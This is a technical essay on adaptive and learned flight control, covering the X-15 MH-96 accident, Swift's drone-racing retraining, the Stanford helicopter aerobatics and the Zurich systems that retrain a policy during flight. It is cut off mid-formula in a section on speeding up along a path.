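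Tang and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and can push in any direction without tilting, which a real quadrotor cannot do. Training covered winds up to 6 m/s. At 10 m/s, the reported error fell from 0.275 with the ordinary rule to 0.071 with theirs. They label these figures root-mean-square errors, but their printed formula has no square root. If the formula is right, the typical error fell by about half rather than three quarters.

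Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Control System Helps Autonomous Drones Stay on Target in Uncertain Environments* describes the training data as "15 minutes of flight time", but the flights were simulated. Like Neural-Fly's, the system's stability proof shows that the error converges to a region whose size depends on how badly the learned features fit.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) replaces the update rule with a trained policy. A conventional controller calculates the aileron, elevator and rudder movements from a model of the aircraft. The policy observes the recent errors and outputs 12 rates of change, one for each coefficient that corrects the model, so it affects the control surfaces only through the conventional controller.

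The policy trained for 130 million steps in simulation. The published test, also simulated, covers one representative flight, in which the policy followed its commands accurately except where a safety filter overrode them. The only stability result is for a separate disturbance observer, which works like the one-coefficient estimator. If the disturbance's rate of change is limited, the estimation error settles below that limit divided by the observer's own rate. The learned update rule has no such proof, so the design keeps the small number of coefficients but loses the guarantee that made adaptive control attractive.

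### The X-15 accident

The main historical objection concerns the X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air and almost useless at high altitude, so no single setting suited a whole flight. On one of the three aircraft, the MH-96 controller adjusted its own gain, the number that multiplies an error to produce a surface movement. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control system began to oscillate, on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

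The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. The aircraft responded almost uniformly across very different conditions, and the designers didn't need precise aerodynamic data. But NASA found that the gain sometimes rose past the stable limit. Lost motion in the mechanical linkages and saturation in the electronics then made the aircraft's movements grow.

The last of the 65 flights, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the equipment for high-altitude conditions, because managers did not class it as critical to flight. Warning lights came on, the controls became unreliable, and the aircraft's nose drifted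 to the right.

Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets but did not correct the drift, and the aircraft entered a spin. It came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Disengaging the MH-96, as the procedure required, would probably have prevented the oscillation.

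Adams's part in the accident is less certain. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original investigation thought vertigo contributed, since nothing else seemed to explain why he missed the drift. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. They point to his heavy workload and a two-mode cockpit instrument that he apparently misread. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground controllers had aborted it when the warnings appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures.

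*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Defenders of adaptive control can fairly reply that the MH-96 controller had no stability proof and deliberately operated near instability. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed a replacement with a stability proof. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes a design that also allows for the limited travel of the control surfaces. This matters because a proof that assumes perfect actuators would not have covered surfaces already moving as far and as fast as they could.

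### The Rohrs counterexample and parameter drift

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that an adaptive controller with a stability proof could fail for a similar reason. They simulated a simple system that, according to the designer's model, was stable at any feedback gain. They then added a fast component that the model left out, which settled in about a third of a second. With it, the system became unstable at a gain of about 17 and oscillated at roughly 2.6 cycles per second. The adaptive rule did not limit the gain, so it could raise it past that point.

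A small, steady oscillation in the measurements was enough to make the system unstable. The rule for adjusting the gain multiplied the measured output by the error, and both contained the same oscillation. The product therefore included the square of the oscillation, which is never negative, so it did not average out to zero and the gain crept upwards. Tracking could look good for a long time before the instability appeared.

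Coefficients can also drift because the flight data don't contain enough information to determine them. Suppose a quadrotor hovers with a thrust command of 12.5 m/s², taking gravity as 10. The missing 2.5 could come from a steady downward push, or from motors that deliver 20% less thrust than commanded. The hover data fit both explanations, as well as a nonsensical combination of a 40% thrust loss and an upward push of 2.5, so noise can move the estimates to those values without any visible error. If the motors are really 20% weak and the aircraft then climbs with a command of 20, the true shortfall is 4, but the drifted estimates predict 5.5.

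Changing the thrust often enough, which engineers call persistent excitation, would separate the two causes. But deliberately disturbing a flight to identify its coefficients makes the tracking worse.

### Limits on the coefficients, and the F-15 flights

One of several defences is leakage, which pulls each coefficient towards zero so that it decays instead of drifting when the data no longer support it. The term $-\lambda\hat a$ does this in Neural-Fly. Leakage also introduces a small permanent error. Adding a leak of 0.1 per second to the one-coefficient estimator makes it settle at 95% of the true disturbance. Tang and colleagues have not yet derived a leakage version of their rule.

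Projection stops a coefficient at a preset boundary but does not ensure that its value is correct. In one simulation by Raguse and colleagues, who use projection, the adaptive part processed the safety filter's changes to commands as errors in the aircraft model and adjusted its coefficients to cancel them. The coefficients climbed to incorrect values at their boundaries. The team fixed this by including the filter's changes in the reference behaviour that the adaptive part is designed to match.

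Filtering, as in L1, keeps rapid corrections from exciting fast motor or structural dynamics that the model omits. Designers still need to know roughly how fast those dynamics are before they can choose the filter.

In the 2000s, NASA tested adaptation on a piloted aircraft, a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted its weights in flight. To imitate damage, engineers held one side of the horizontal tail still, which made the aircraft roll when the pilot commanded pitch. NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft also tended towards pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Standard stability proofs treat the pilot's commands as an outside input, so they do not rule out oscillations that the pilot and the controller produce together.

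## Retraining between flights with real data

Retraining a policy between flights can produce behavior that adjusting a few coefficients cannot, such as a different line through a gate or a gentler entry into a turn. Its supporters want the policy to learn from real flights, but they keep the training on the ground, where engineers can test each new version before it flies.

### The cycle

Each round of retraining starts with a flight log of sensor readings, commands and motion. Engineers correct the simulator where its predictions for the same commands differ from the log. They then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, test it and load it onto the aircraft.

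Nearly all the practice still takes place in simulation, since a flight log may last only a minute. The real flights supply the correction. If $f(s_t, a_t)$ is the acceleration that the physics model predicts and $\dot v_t$ the acceleration that the aircraft measured, the unexplained part, or residual, is

$$r_t = \dot v_t - f(s_t, a_t)$$

Engineers fit a function $\hat r(s,a)$, called the residual model, to these values. They add it to the physics model to form a hybrid model, and then train the policy in it.

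The memoryless controller hovered 31 cm too low with a 60 g payload. At that height it was commanding 12.9 m/s², whereas hovering in the simulator requires 9.81 m/s², so the log contains a residual of about −3.1 m/s². A policy retrained with that correction would command 12.9 m/s² at the target height, which would eliminate the offset. If someone then removed the load, the retrained policy would hover 31 cm too high.

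A constant correction of 3.1 m/s² is also accurate only near hover. At a command of 20 m/s², the loaded aircraft falls short by 4.8 m/s². A policy that learned to climb hard in the corrected simulator would therefore get less lift in flight than it had in training. The log of that climb would record the larger shortfall, so engineers may need to repeat the cycle using the new data.

### Swift's two residual models

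The best-known use of the cycle is Swift, a system that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built to race a drone around a 75 m lap with seven gates (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Its policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, converts 31 numbers into a thrust and body-rate command. Of these numbers, 15 describe the drone's position, velocity and attitude, 12 describe the corners of the next gate, and 4 describe the previous command. The first round of training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation, and did not randomize the drone's physical properties.

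The team then flew the full three-lap course three times with this first policy, for about 50 seconds of flight in total. Motion-capture cameras supplied the policy with its position, so errors in the onboard estimate could not send the aircraft off course. Meanwhile, the aircraft recorded the position estimate from its own camera and inertial sensor. The difference between this estimate and the motion-capture position gave the sensing error at every point on the track.

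At racing speed, images blur, the vision system loses track of visual features, and the position estimate drifts. Drift is harder to simulate than ordinary noise because it persists. Random errors that change at every step largely cancel out, but an estimate that is 30 cm off now will probably be about 30 cm off a moment later, and the policy will steer by it all the way to the gate. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled the drift with nine Gaussian processes, one for each component of position, velocity and attitude. A Gaussian process treats the errors in two states $z_i$ and $z_j$ as related according to how similar the states are:

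$$\kappa(z_i, z_j) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - z_j)^\top L^{-2}(z_i - z_j)\right) + \sigma_n^2$$

$L$ sets how far apart two states must be before their errors become unrelated, and the two $\sigma$ terms set the size of the drift and of the remaining noise. If $L$ were one metre for position, the exponential term would be 0.61 for points one metre apart and 0.01 for points three metres apart. The team could draw any number of different but realistic drifts from the fitted model, and it trained the policy with them.

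The model for the aircraft's motion is much simpler. For each simulated state and thrust command, it finds the five most similar moments in the log and uses their unexplained accelerations to predict the unexplained acceleration in the simulated case. The log contained between 800 and 1,000 moments to draw on. The team chose a method without randomness because the motion errors were largely the same from run to run, while the sensing errors varied.

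This kind of lookup returns an answer even when the five closest moments are not close, so its corrections are most reliable near the line that the first policy flew. Swift also relied on real data beyond the 50 seconds, because the team had already fitted the physics model's aerodynamic coefficients to motion-capture recordings from the same track.

### What retraining changed

Retraining used another 20 million simulated steps, which would take about ten minutes at the speed of the first round. It changed only the control policy, not the network that finds gates in the camera image. Afterwards the policy could fly with onboard sensing alone.

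The evidence that Swift succeeded because of retraining comes from simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a policy trained only in the idealized simulator, one trained with randomization, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the track in ideal conditions, but only Swift could finish a lap with realistic sensing errors or realistic aerodynamics. The team concedes that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulated sensing errors came from the same residual model that Swift had trained with. When the team gave the other methods the same sensing model, they got further round the track, though Swift was still the only one to complete it reliably.

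The team ran the cycle a second time, fitting new residuals to flights of the retrained policy. In simulation, the second retrained policy differed from the first by about 9 cm in its distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 seconds in lap time. For comparison, the difference in single-lap times between Swift and the human pilots was 0.16 seconds. The second log apparently added little because the aircraft and track were the same. The second round might have corrected much more if a propeller had been bent or the course had changed.

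The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich. The three human champions had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of the 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds against Vanover's 17.96. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is roughly 41 to 77%, so Swift was competitive with the champions, but the races don't establish whether it would beat them more often than not.

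Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying more slowly than the opponent. Further rounds of retraining might have reduced the gate collisions but not the collisions with opponents, because Swift, like the Delft drone, received no information about other aircraft.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

Each log covers only the conditions that the current policy reaches. One way to fill the gaps is to explore by deliberately flying the aircraft into states that the model predicts badly. The E³ family of algorithms does this systematically and has been proven to reach near-optimal performance. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that doing this with a helicopter would crash it. Their own first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring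 the aircraft's limits. He moved the sticks through their extreme positions, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

One proposed method starts with a demonstration. A teacher flies the task several times, and a model is fitted to the recordings. An algorithm then finds the best policy for that model, and the helicopter flies it, so each policy flown is the best attempt so far at doing the task well. If the policy performs about as well as the teacher, the process stops. Otherwise, the new recording is added to the earlier ones and the cycle repeats.

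The argument that this suffices begins with a bound on how far a model can mislead. Suppose the model's predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in a set of familiar situations, and a policy $\pi$ leaves that set with probability at most $\eta$. Over $H$ steps, with at most $R_{\max}$ reward per step, its expected total reward $U$ in the real system $M$ and in the model $\hat M$ can differ only by

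$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the teacher flies, so it predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The algorithm could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it did choose must do at least as well in the model. If that policy then does clearly worse than the teacher's in real flight, the model must have been wrong about some situation the policy reached, and the flight has recorded data about that situation. A model can contain only a limited number of such errors, so the rounds of retraining must end.

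The proof assumes that the aircraft behaves the same way in every round, the state is fully known, the reward formula is given, and an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for the model. It also assumes that the system has either a finite number of states or a next state that is a linear function of known features and the commands, plus random noise.

Even then, the proof guarantees only that the policy will perform as well as the teacher. If the model wrongly predicts that some faster manoeuvre will fail, no policy will attempt it, so no flight will correct the mistake. The proof also does not rule out a crash during training, since a badly flown round counts as useful data.

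The numbers in the proof don't predict how much data is needed in practice. Consider a toy problem with ten states, two commands, ten steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. According to the formula, more than ten trillion demonstrations are enough to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95% confidence. Fewer may also be enough, so only experiments can show how many rounds a real helicopter needs.

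### The Stanford helicopters

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used the same cycle with a 6 kg model helicopter and needed at most three rounds. They calculated the helicopter's feedback formulas with an optimal-control algorithm instead of training a neural network.

For flips and rolls, a pilot flew upright for five minutes while moving each control back and forth at increasing frequency. The model fitted to this data was good enough for the first controllers to work. The team relied on the model's physics for inverted flight because the sensors were too inaccurate upside down to provide usable data. For funnels, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a steep circle, the first controllers performed less well, so the team repeated the cycle twice.

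Later manoeuvres broke the proof's assumption that the helicopter's state is fully known. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, report that their basic model mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to three times gravity during some aerobatics. They attribute these errors to the air that the rotor stirs up, which strongly affects the helicopter but which no onboard sensor measures.

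The team dealt with this by learning a separate correction to the basic model for each part of each manoeuvre. After recording 20 minutes of general flight data, they had the pilot demonstrate the manoeuvre about ten times and kept roughly the best five recordings. An algorithm stretched and compressed these in time until matching parts lined up, then estimated the path the pilot had been trying to fly and the basic model's error at each point along it. If the helicopter's first autonomous attempt was unsatisfactory, the team used the log of that flight to update the model as well.

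Abbeel and colleagues could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre this way in less than an hour, and they report that its performance matched and often exceeded their expert pilot's. They also landed it 25 times with the engine disabled, without damage. A controller that damaged the helicopter in 11% of landings would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making 25 landings without damage. The corrections apply only along the demonstrated path, so a new manoeuvre generally needs new demonstrations.

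### Real data for control, simulated data for vision

A flight log can be used to train part of the network directly as well as to correct the simulator, but training on a small dataset can make the network perform worse. In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) taught a 27 g quadrotor to fly along corridors using only a small greyscale camera. The quadrotor flew at a constant height of 40 cm and a constant speed of 0.3 m/s, and the network controlled only how fast it turned.

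The team first trained a network on 17 million data points from 16 simulated buildings. The buildings came from scans of real ones and looked varied and realistic, but the simulated aircraft was little more than a floating camera. The team then flew the trained network in one real corridor for an hour, collecting 14,000 data points. Each battery lasted about four minutes, so this took at least 15 flights.

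The hour of real flight data was informative about how the aircraft drifts and turns, but it covered only one corridor. Kang and colleagues therefore copied the image-processing layers from the network trained in simulation and froze them. They used the real data to train only the later layers, which predict whether a series of turns will lead to a collision within three seconds. Four times a second during flight, a search procedure uses these predictions to compare many series of turns and executes the first turn of the best one.

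The team tested each method five times in a straight corridor that was not in the real data. Each flight ended at a collision or after 86 seconds, which was long enough to reach the far end.

| Training | Median time to collision (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 16.5 |
| Simulation, then all layers retrained on real data | 6.0 |
| Simulation, then all but the image layers retrained on real data | 6.5 |
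| Real data only | 7.8 |
| Simulated image layers, new collision predictor from real data | 85.8 |

Continuing to train the network from simulation on real data made its typical flight shorter. Freezing the image layers did not prevent this, so the learning method must have mattered too. The original network estimates the total reward far into the future and learns partly from its own estimates, which tends to be unstable with little data. The new predictor learns only from whether a collision happened. Some flights with the retrained networks went much further, and the exact ranking is uncertain with only five flights per method. Still, the gap between 86 seconds and the rest is large.

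Retraining on real flights can correct only mistakes that the aircraft made, or nearly made, during those flights. In a curved corridor, the successful method completed three of five flights, and some of the failures ended at a glass door. The real data contained no glass doors, and in the simulator the aircraft could fly straight through many of them.

### AI agents on crewed jets

The US Air Force and DARPA, the American defence research agency, are testing AI agents on full-size fighters with a pilot aboard. In July 2026, an agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida as part of the VENOM programme. According to *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026), ground tests and simulation had been under way since 2024, and the modified jets made airworthiness flights in June before any agent took control. An added kit connects the agent to the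 flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. The pilot monitors the agent and can take over with a switch.

An earlier programme flew an agent in close-range mock combat on the X-62A, an experimental jet. VENOM uses ordinary F-16s, and Taylor (2026), in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, reports that flight tests of several different agents on these aircraft will come next. Neither Smith nor Taylor reports that an agent on either aircraft learned in the air or describes how engineers revised the X-62A's agents between flights. The VENOM flights therefore provide evidence about careful testing before and during flight, but little about retraining from flight data.

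Testing a new version of the controller is less dangerous when a pilot aboard can switch it off, provided the pilot notices the problem and has enough height to recover. Small quadrotors have no one aboard, and near a gate there is only a fraction of a second to recover.

### When the aircraft changes faster than the cycle

The main objection to retraining between flights is that it is slow. Swift's retraining would take about ten minutes, not counting the time to fit the residual models or test the result. Kang's team needed an hour of flight before the second stage of training could begin. Conditions can change faster than this: a gust passes in seconds, a racing battery drains in minutes, and a payload can shift at any moment. By the time the new policy is ready, the conditions in the log may be gone, and learning them may have made the policy worse, as with the quadrotor that hovers too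 high once its load is removed.

This objection applied to Swift even indoors, because its vision system relied on the track looking the same in the race as in training. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarizes a commentary by Guido de Croon, who said Swift would have to handle wind, changing light and less clearly marked gates, among other things, before it could win on any course.

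Supporters can answer that many differences last much longer than a retraining cycle. A bent propeller stays bent until someone replaces it, and a heavier camera adds the same weight on every flight. For faster changes, engineers can combine retraining with quicker corrections in flight. Stanford's helicopter controllers did this in 2006, using integral terms for orientation to counter wind and remaining model errors, and the funnels improved considerably as a result.

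The delay also gives engineers time to run the new policy through thousands of simulated flights and keep the old one if the new one is worse. This test is weaker if it uses the same corrected simulator as the training, because a policy that exploits a mistake in the simulator will pass. Flight recordings that weren't used to fit the simulator give a more independent check, and so does a cautious first flight.

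Testing cannot help an aircraft that meets a new condition during a flight, so Pan, Xing and their colleagues want to make the retraining cycle short enough to fit within a single flight.

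## Retraining the network during flight

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built two systems that run the whole retraining cycle while a quadrotor is in the air. Pan and colleagues built theirs to keep a quadrotor on target when its load or the wind changes. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar cycle to make a quadrotor fly faster. In both systems, a computer on the ground retrains the policy, runs it and sends commands to the aircraft 50 times a second.

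### The case for changing the weights in the air

Pan and colleagues let the policy overfit to current conditions and refit it when they change, rather than training one policy as a compromise among many conditions.

Preparation also takes much less time. Pan's team trained its starting policy on simple physics, without randomization, for 4.5 million simulated steps, which took about 15 seconds. The same team needed 20 million steps and about two hours to train DATT, the fixed policy that receives an estimate of the disturbing force.

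One objection is that only the model needs to change in flight. A predictive controller repeatedly uses a model to find the commands that should work best, so it can use a better model immediately. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a real quadrotor with 35% extra payload tracked its path better when its neural model adapted in flight than with a non-adaptive controller.

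Another alternative is to freeze the policy and give it the updated model as an input. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (Tan and Tzoumas, 2026) tests such a system in simulation. The policy trains in advance on many randomly chosen disturbance models. In flight, only the coefficients of the current disturbance model change.

Pan and colleagues reply that predictive controllers need to know the aircraft's full state, whereas a policy can work directly from camera data. One of their policies received only the image coordinates of seven points over the last five time steps and its own last three commands. Under a strong simulated disturbance, updating its weights cut the average hovering error from 1.38 m to 0.21 m. This error was still twice that of the policy given the full state, and the updates were less stable. Their argument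 is also weaker against Tan and Tzoumas's design, because a frozen policy could in principle take both image features and disturbance coefficients as inputs.

### Calculating the gradient through a simulator

The Zurich systems update the policy every 5 to 10 seconds on a powerful workstation. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need too many simulated flights to keep up that pace, so the teams use differentiable simulation, which calculates how the reward would change with each of the policy's weights.

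The simulator runs a hybrid model, as in retraining between flights. If $v$ is the velocity, $c$ the commanded thrust per unit mass, $R$ the rotation matrix that gives the aircraft's attitude, $e_3$ the upward direction and $g$ gravity, the acceleration is

$$\dot v = c\,R e_3 - g\,e_3 + a_{\text{res}}(x, u)$$

A small network computes the residual $a_{\text{res}}$ from the state $x$ and the command $u$. Pan and colleagues train it with a penalty for output that changes too steeply with the input, which makes the correction less erratic in conditions missing from the data.

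Stepping this model forward gives the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. The policy with weights $\theta$ chooses $u_t$, so a change in the weights alters the command, the command alters the next state, and that state alters every later command and reward. For the total reward $J$ over $N$ steps, the chain rule adds up all of these effects:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t}\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial u_t}\frac{du_t}{d\theta}\right), \qquad \frac{dx_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\frac{dx_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t}\frac{du_t}{d\theta}$$

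The second formula describes how the weights' effect on one state carries over to the next. Software evaluates it automatically by working backwards through the simulated flight, which is called backpropagation through time.

The payload example shows the calculation in its simplest form. Let the policy have a single weight $b$, the thrust per unit mass that it commands, and let the residual be the missing 2.34 m/s² of lift. After half a second, the height error in metres is

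$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b - 9.81 - 2.34)(0.5)^2 = 0.125\,(b - 12.15)$$

With $b = 9.81$, the aircraft is 0.29 m too low. If the reward is $-h^2$, its slope is $dJ/db = -0.25\,h \approx 0.07$. The slope is positive, so training should raise the thrust. We can calculate this slope from one simulated flight. Proximal policy optimization would have to try many random thrusts and compare their rewards. A real policy also has thousands of weights to adjust at once.

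Pan and colleagues save time by using the residual network to simulate the motion but leaving it out of the derivatives. In the payload example, the physics model predicts that an extra 1 m/s² of commanded thrust raises the aircraft 12.5 cm in half a second, while the loaded aircraft would rise only 9.5 cm. The simplified gradient is therefore too large but has the right sign. In a simulated test, including the residual network in the derivatives lengthened training by about 30% without a clear benefit. Using a detailed model of drag, thrust and the low-level controller instead of the simple physics took about twice as long and gave similar results.

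### Updates every five seconds

Pan and colleagues' system runs three loops in parallel. One sends commands and stores recent states and commands in a buffer, which holds 2 seconds of data for hovering and 5 seconds for following a path. Another refits the residual model to the buffered data every 3 seconds, and each refit takes about 2 seconds.

The remaining loop updates the policy every 5 seconds. It starts from the current weights and trains on ten simulated aircraft for 30 rounds, each with 3 seconds of simulated flight per aircraft, or 15 minutes in total. Training takes about 1.5 seconds, and the new weights then replace the old ones.

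If a load attaches just after a refit has started, the aircraft may, in the worst case, fly for about 11.5 seconds before it receives weights trained with the load. The next refit may begin 3 seconds later and take 2 seconds. The policy update may begin up to 5 seconds after that and take another 1.5 seconds. Until the new weights arrive, the aircraft depends on the feedback in the old weights to stay in the air.

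Pan and colleagues also tested whether an update needs to change the whole network. Their hovering policy has two layers of 512 units and about 273,000 weights. A full update may change all of them. A low-rank update freezes the original weights $W$ of a layer and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows (an illustrative size), the connection between the two large layers has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 262,144. Setting $BA$ to zero restores the policy used at takeoff. Low-rank updates worked about as well as full ones, but they saved little because the policy was small. Pan and colleagues expect them to be more useful for much larger networks.

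### Simulated comparisons with DATT and predictive control

Pan and colleagues compared their system with DATT and with L1-MPC, a predictive controller that uses an L1 estimate of the disturbance. All the comparisons took place in a realistic quadrotor simulator. The team applied a constant extra acceleration along each of the three axes, using 0.5 m/s² for a weak disturbance and 2 m/s² for a strong one. The strong disturbance totals about a third of gravitational acceleration. The table gives average errors in metres.

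| Controller | Hover, weak | Hover, strong | Circle, none | Circle, strong | Figure-eight, weak | Figure-eight, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no updates | 0.328 | 1.228 | 0.365 | 1.479 | 0.492 | 1.363 |
| L1-MPC | 0.134 | 0.552 | 0.113 | 0.410 | 0.121 | 0.281 |
| DATT | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.058 | crash | 0.082 | crash |
| Full weight updates | 0.008 | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.349 | 0.045 | 0.137 |
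| Low-rank updates | 0.015 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.326 | 0.059 | 0.110 |

Under the strong disturbance, full weight updates left a hovering error of 0.105 m, compared with 0.231 m for DATT and 0.552 m for L1-MPC. DATT crashed on both paths, but it had trained with disturbances of at most 1 m/s² per axis, and Pan and colleagues deliberately chose a strong disturbance outside that range. The crashes therefore don't show that a fixed policy trained up to 2 m/s² would also crash. When Pan and colleagues widened DATT's training range, however, it learned more slowly and reached lower rewards.

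Within its range, DATT often did as well as full weight updates or better. On the circle under the weak disturbance, its error was 0.040 m, compared with 0.096 m for L1-MPC and 0.135 m for full weight updates. On the figure-eight, weight updates were more accurate than both DATT and L1-MPC.

The errors were measured after each controller had settled, so they also leave out how far the aircraft strayed beforehand, which could matter more than the final error near a wall. The hovering figures are final errors, after about 30 seconds for the updated policies and 10 seconds for the others. The path-following figures cover the last 10 seconds of a minute-long flight.

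In another simulation, a weak disturbance reversed direction every 15 seconds. Each time, the policy adapted within two updates (about 10 seconds) and stayed stable. If the disturbance had reversed every 5 seconds, the policy would have spent much of the flight trained for the previous direction. Xing and colleagues point out that both Zurich systems fit one correction to the current condition and have to refit it after every change.

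### Real flights with a stand and a fan

Pan and colleagues then flew two real quadrotors weighing 190 g and 600 g. They fixed a 70 g stand beneath the smaller one, which made its drag uneven, and pointed a fan at it. The resulting wind force depended on the aircraft's motion, whereas the force in the simulations was constant. The hovering policy compensated after two or three updates.

The larger aircraft flew a figure-eight. Its first laps were poor because the simple physics model did not match the aircraft, but tracking improved greatly within a few updates. The image-based policy also learned to hover, though less steadily. A computer generated its seven image points from the aircraft's measured position, so the test did not include the blur and recognition errors of a real camera.

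These flights show that weight updates can work on real aircraft within about 10 to 15 seconds. The flights did not include DATT or L1-MPC, so the claim that updating the weights is more accurate than either is supported only by simulation.

### Why a policy exploits its model

Ren and colleagues observe that the earlier system typically flew at 1 to 2 m/s. Flying faster puts the aircraft in conditions it has not yet recorded, where the residual model is least reliable.

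Training makes this worse because the policy learns whatever earns reward in the model, even when the reward comes from the model's mistakes. Researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose the residual model has learned from flights below 3 m/s and predicts too much drag at 6 m/s. A simulated aircraft can then brake later than a real one. Because later braking gives faster laps, the policy will learn to brake late, and the real aircraft will overshoot the turn.

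Small errors also build up over a simulated flight, since each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens. If every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

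If, for illustration, $\varepsilon = 1$ cm and $L = 1.1$, the error is at most 16 cm after 10 steps (0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second) and at most 11.6 m after 50 steps. If feedback shrinks errors so that $L$ is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 cm. This may help explain why Pan and colleagues could train gentle hovering with 150-step flights, while fast flight needed more caution.

Ren and colleagues use short simulated flights and start each one from the aircraft's latest measured state. They call this anchoring. The policy then practises close to the aircraft's real state, in conditions the residual model has just learned from, and each simulated flight ends before the errors have grown much.

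Earlier work on other robots supports the use of short flights. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used a learned model to train a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With short rollouts, the model's predicted rewards closely matched those in the original simulator, so the policy was apparently not exploiting errors in the model. Rollouts of 200 steps produced worse policies than shorter rollouts did, even though the model was accurate enough for them.

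As another remedy, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data wherever a policy has exploited the model, then retraining the model. Both Zurich systems do this continuously. However, the aircraft has to make the mistake in flight before the log can include it, so the remedy works only if the aircraft survives.

Another safeguard is to train several models and compare their predictions, since disagreement is a sign that they are extrapolating beyond the data. Pan and colleagues train three residual networks but average their predictions instead of using disagreement as a warning.

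### A better correction for fast flight

Ren and colleagues also extended the residual model to correct the rotation rates, where Pan's version corrects only the acceleration. They did this because at higher speeds, air resistance also twists the aircraft and the low-level controller lags behind the commanded rotation.

The two versions also learn from different targets. Pan's learns from measured accelerations, which are noisy. If the velocity readings are 0.02 seconds apart, a 1 cm/s error in the difference between them becomes an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s². Ren's predicts the next position, velocity and attitude, and trains on the difference between that prediction and the measured state. The physics calculation turns the aircraft part of the way during each step, so an error in rotation also causes an error in position.

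Each cycle takes about 9 seconds on the workstation's graphics processor, 3 for the residual model and 6 for the policy. The policy has two layers of 256 units, which makes it smaller than Pan's, and it calculates a command in about 100 microseconds. The aircraft keeps flying with the old weights while the workstation trains new ones.

### The rule for speeding up

The aircraft follows a fixed path on an adjustable schedule. A time scale $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the schedule, so $\alpha = 0.5$ means flying the same path in half the time. This doubles the speed and quadruples the acceleration needed at each point. A computer repeatedly adjusts $\alpha$ to reduce a cost $C$:

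$$C(\alpha) = \lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\Psi\big(E_k(\alpha) - E_{\text{th}}\big), \qquad \Psi(z) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(1 + e^{\kappa z}\right)$$

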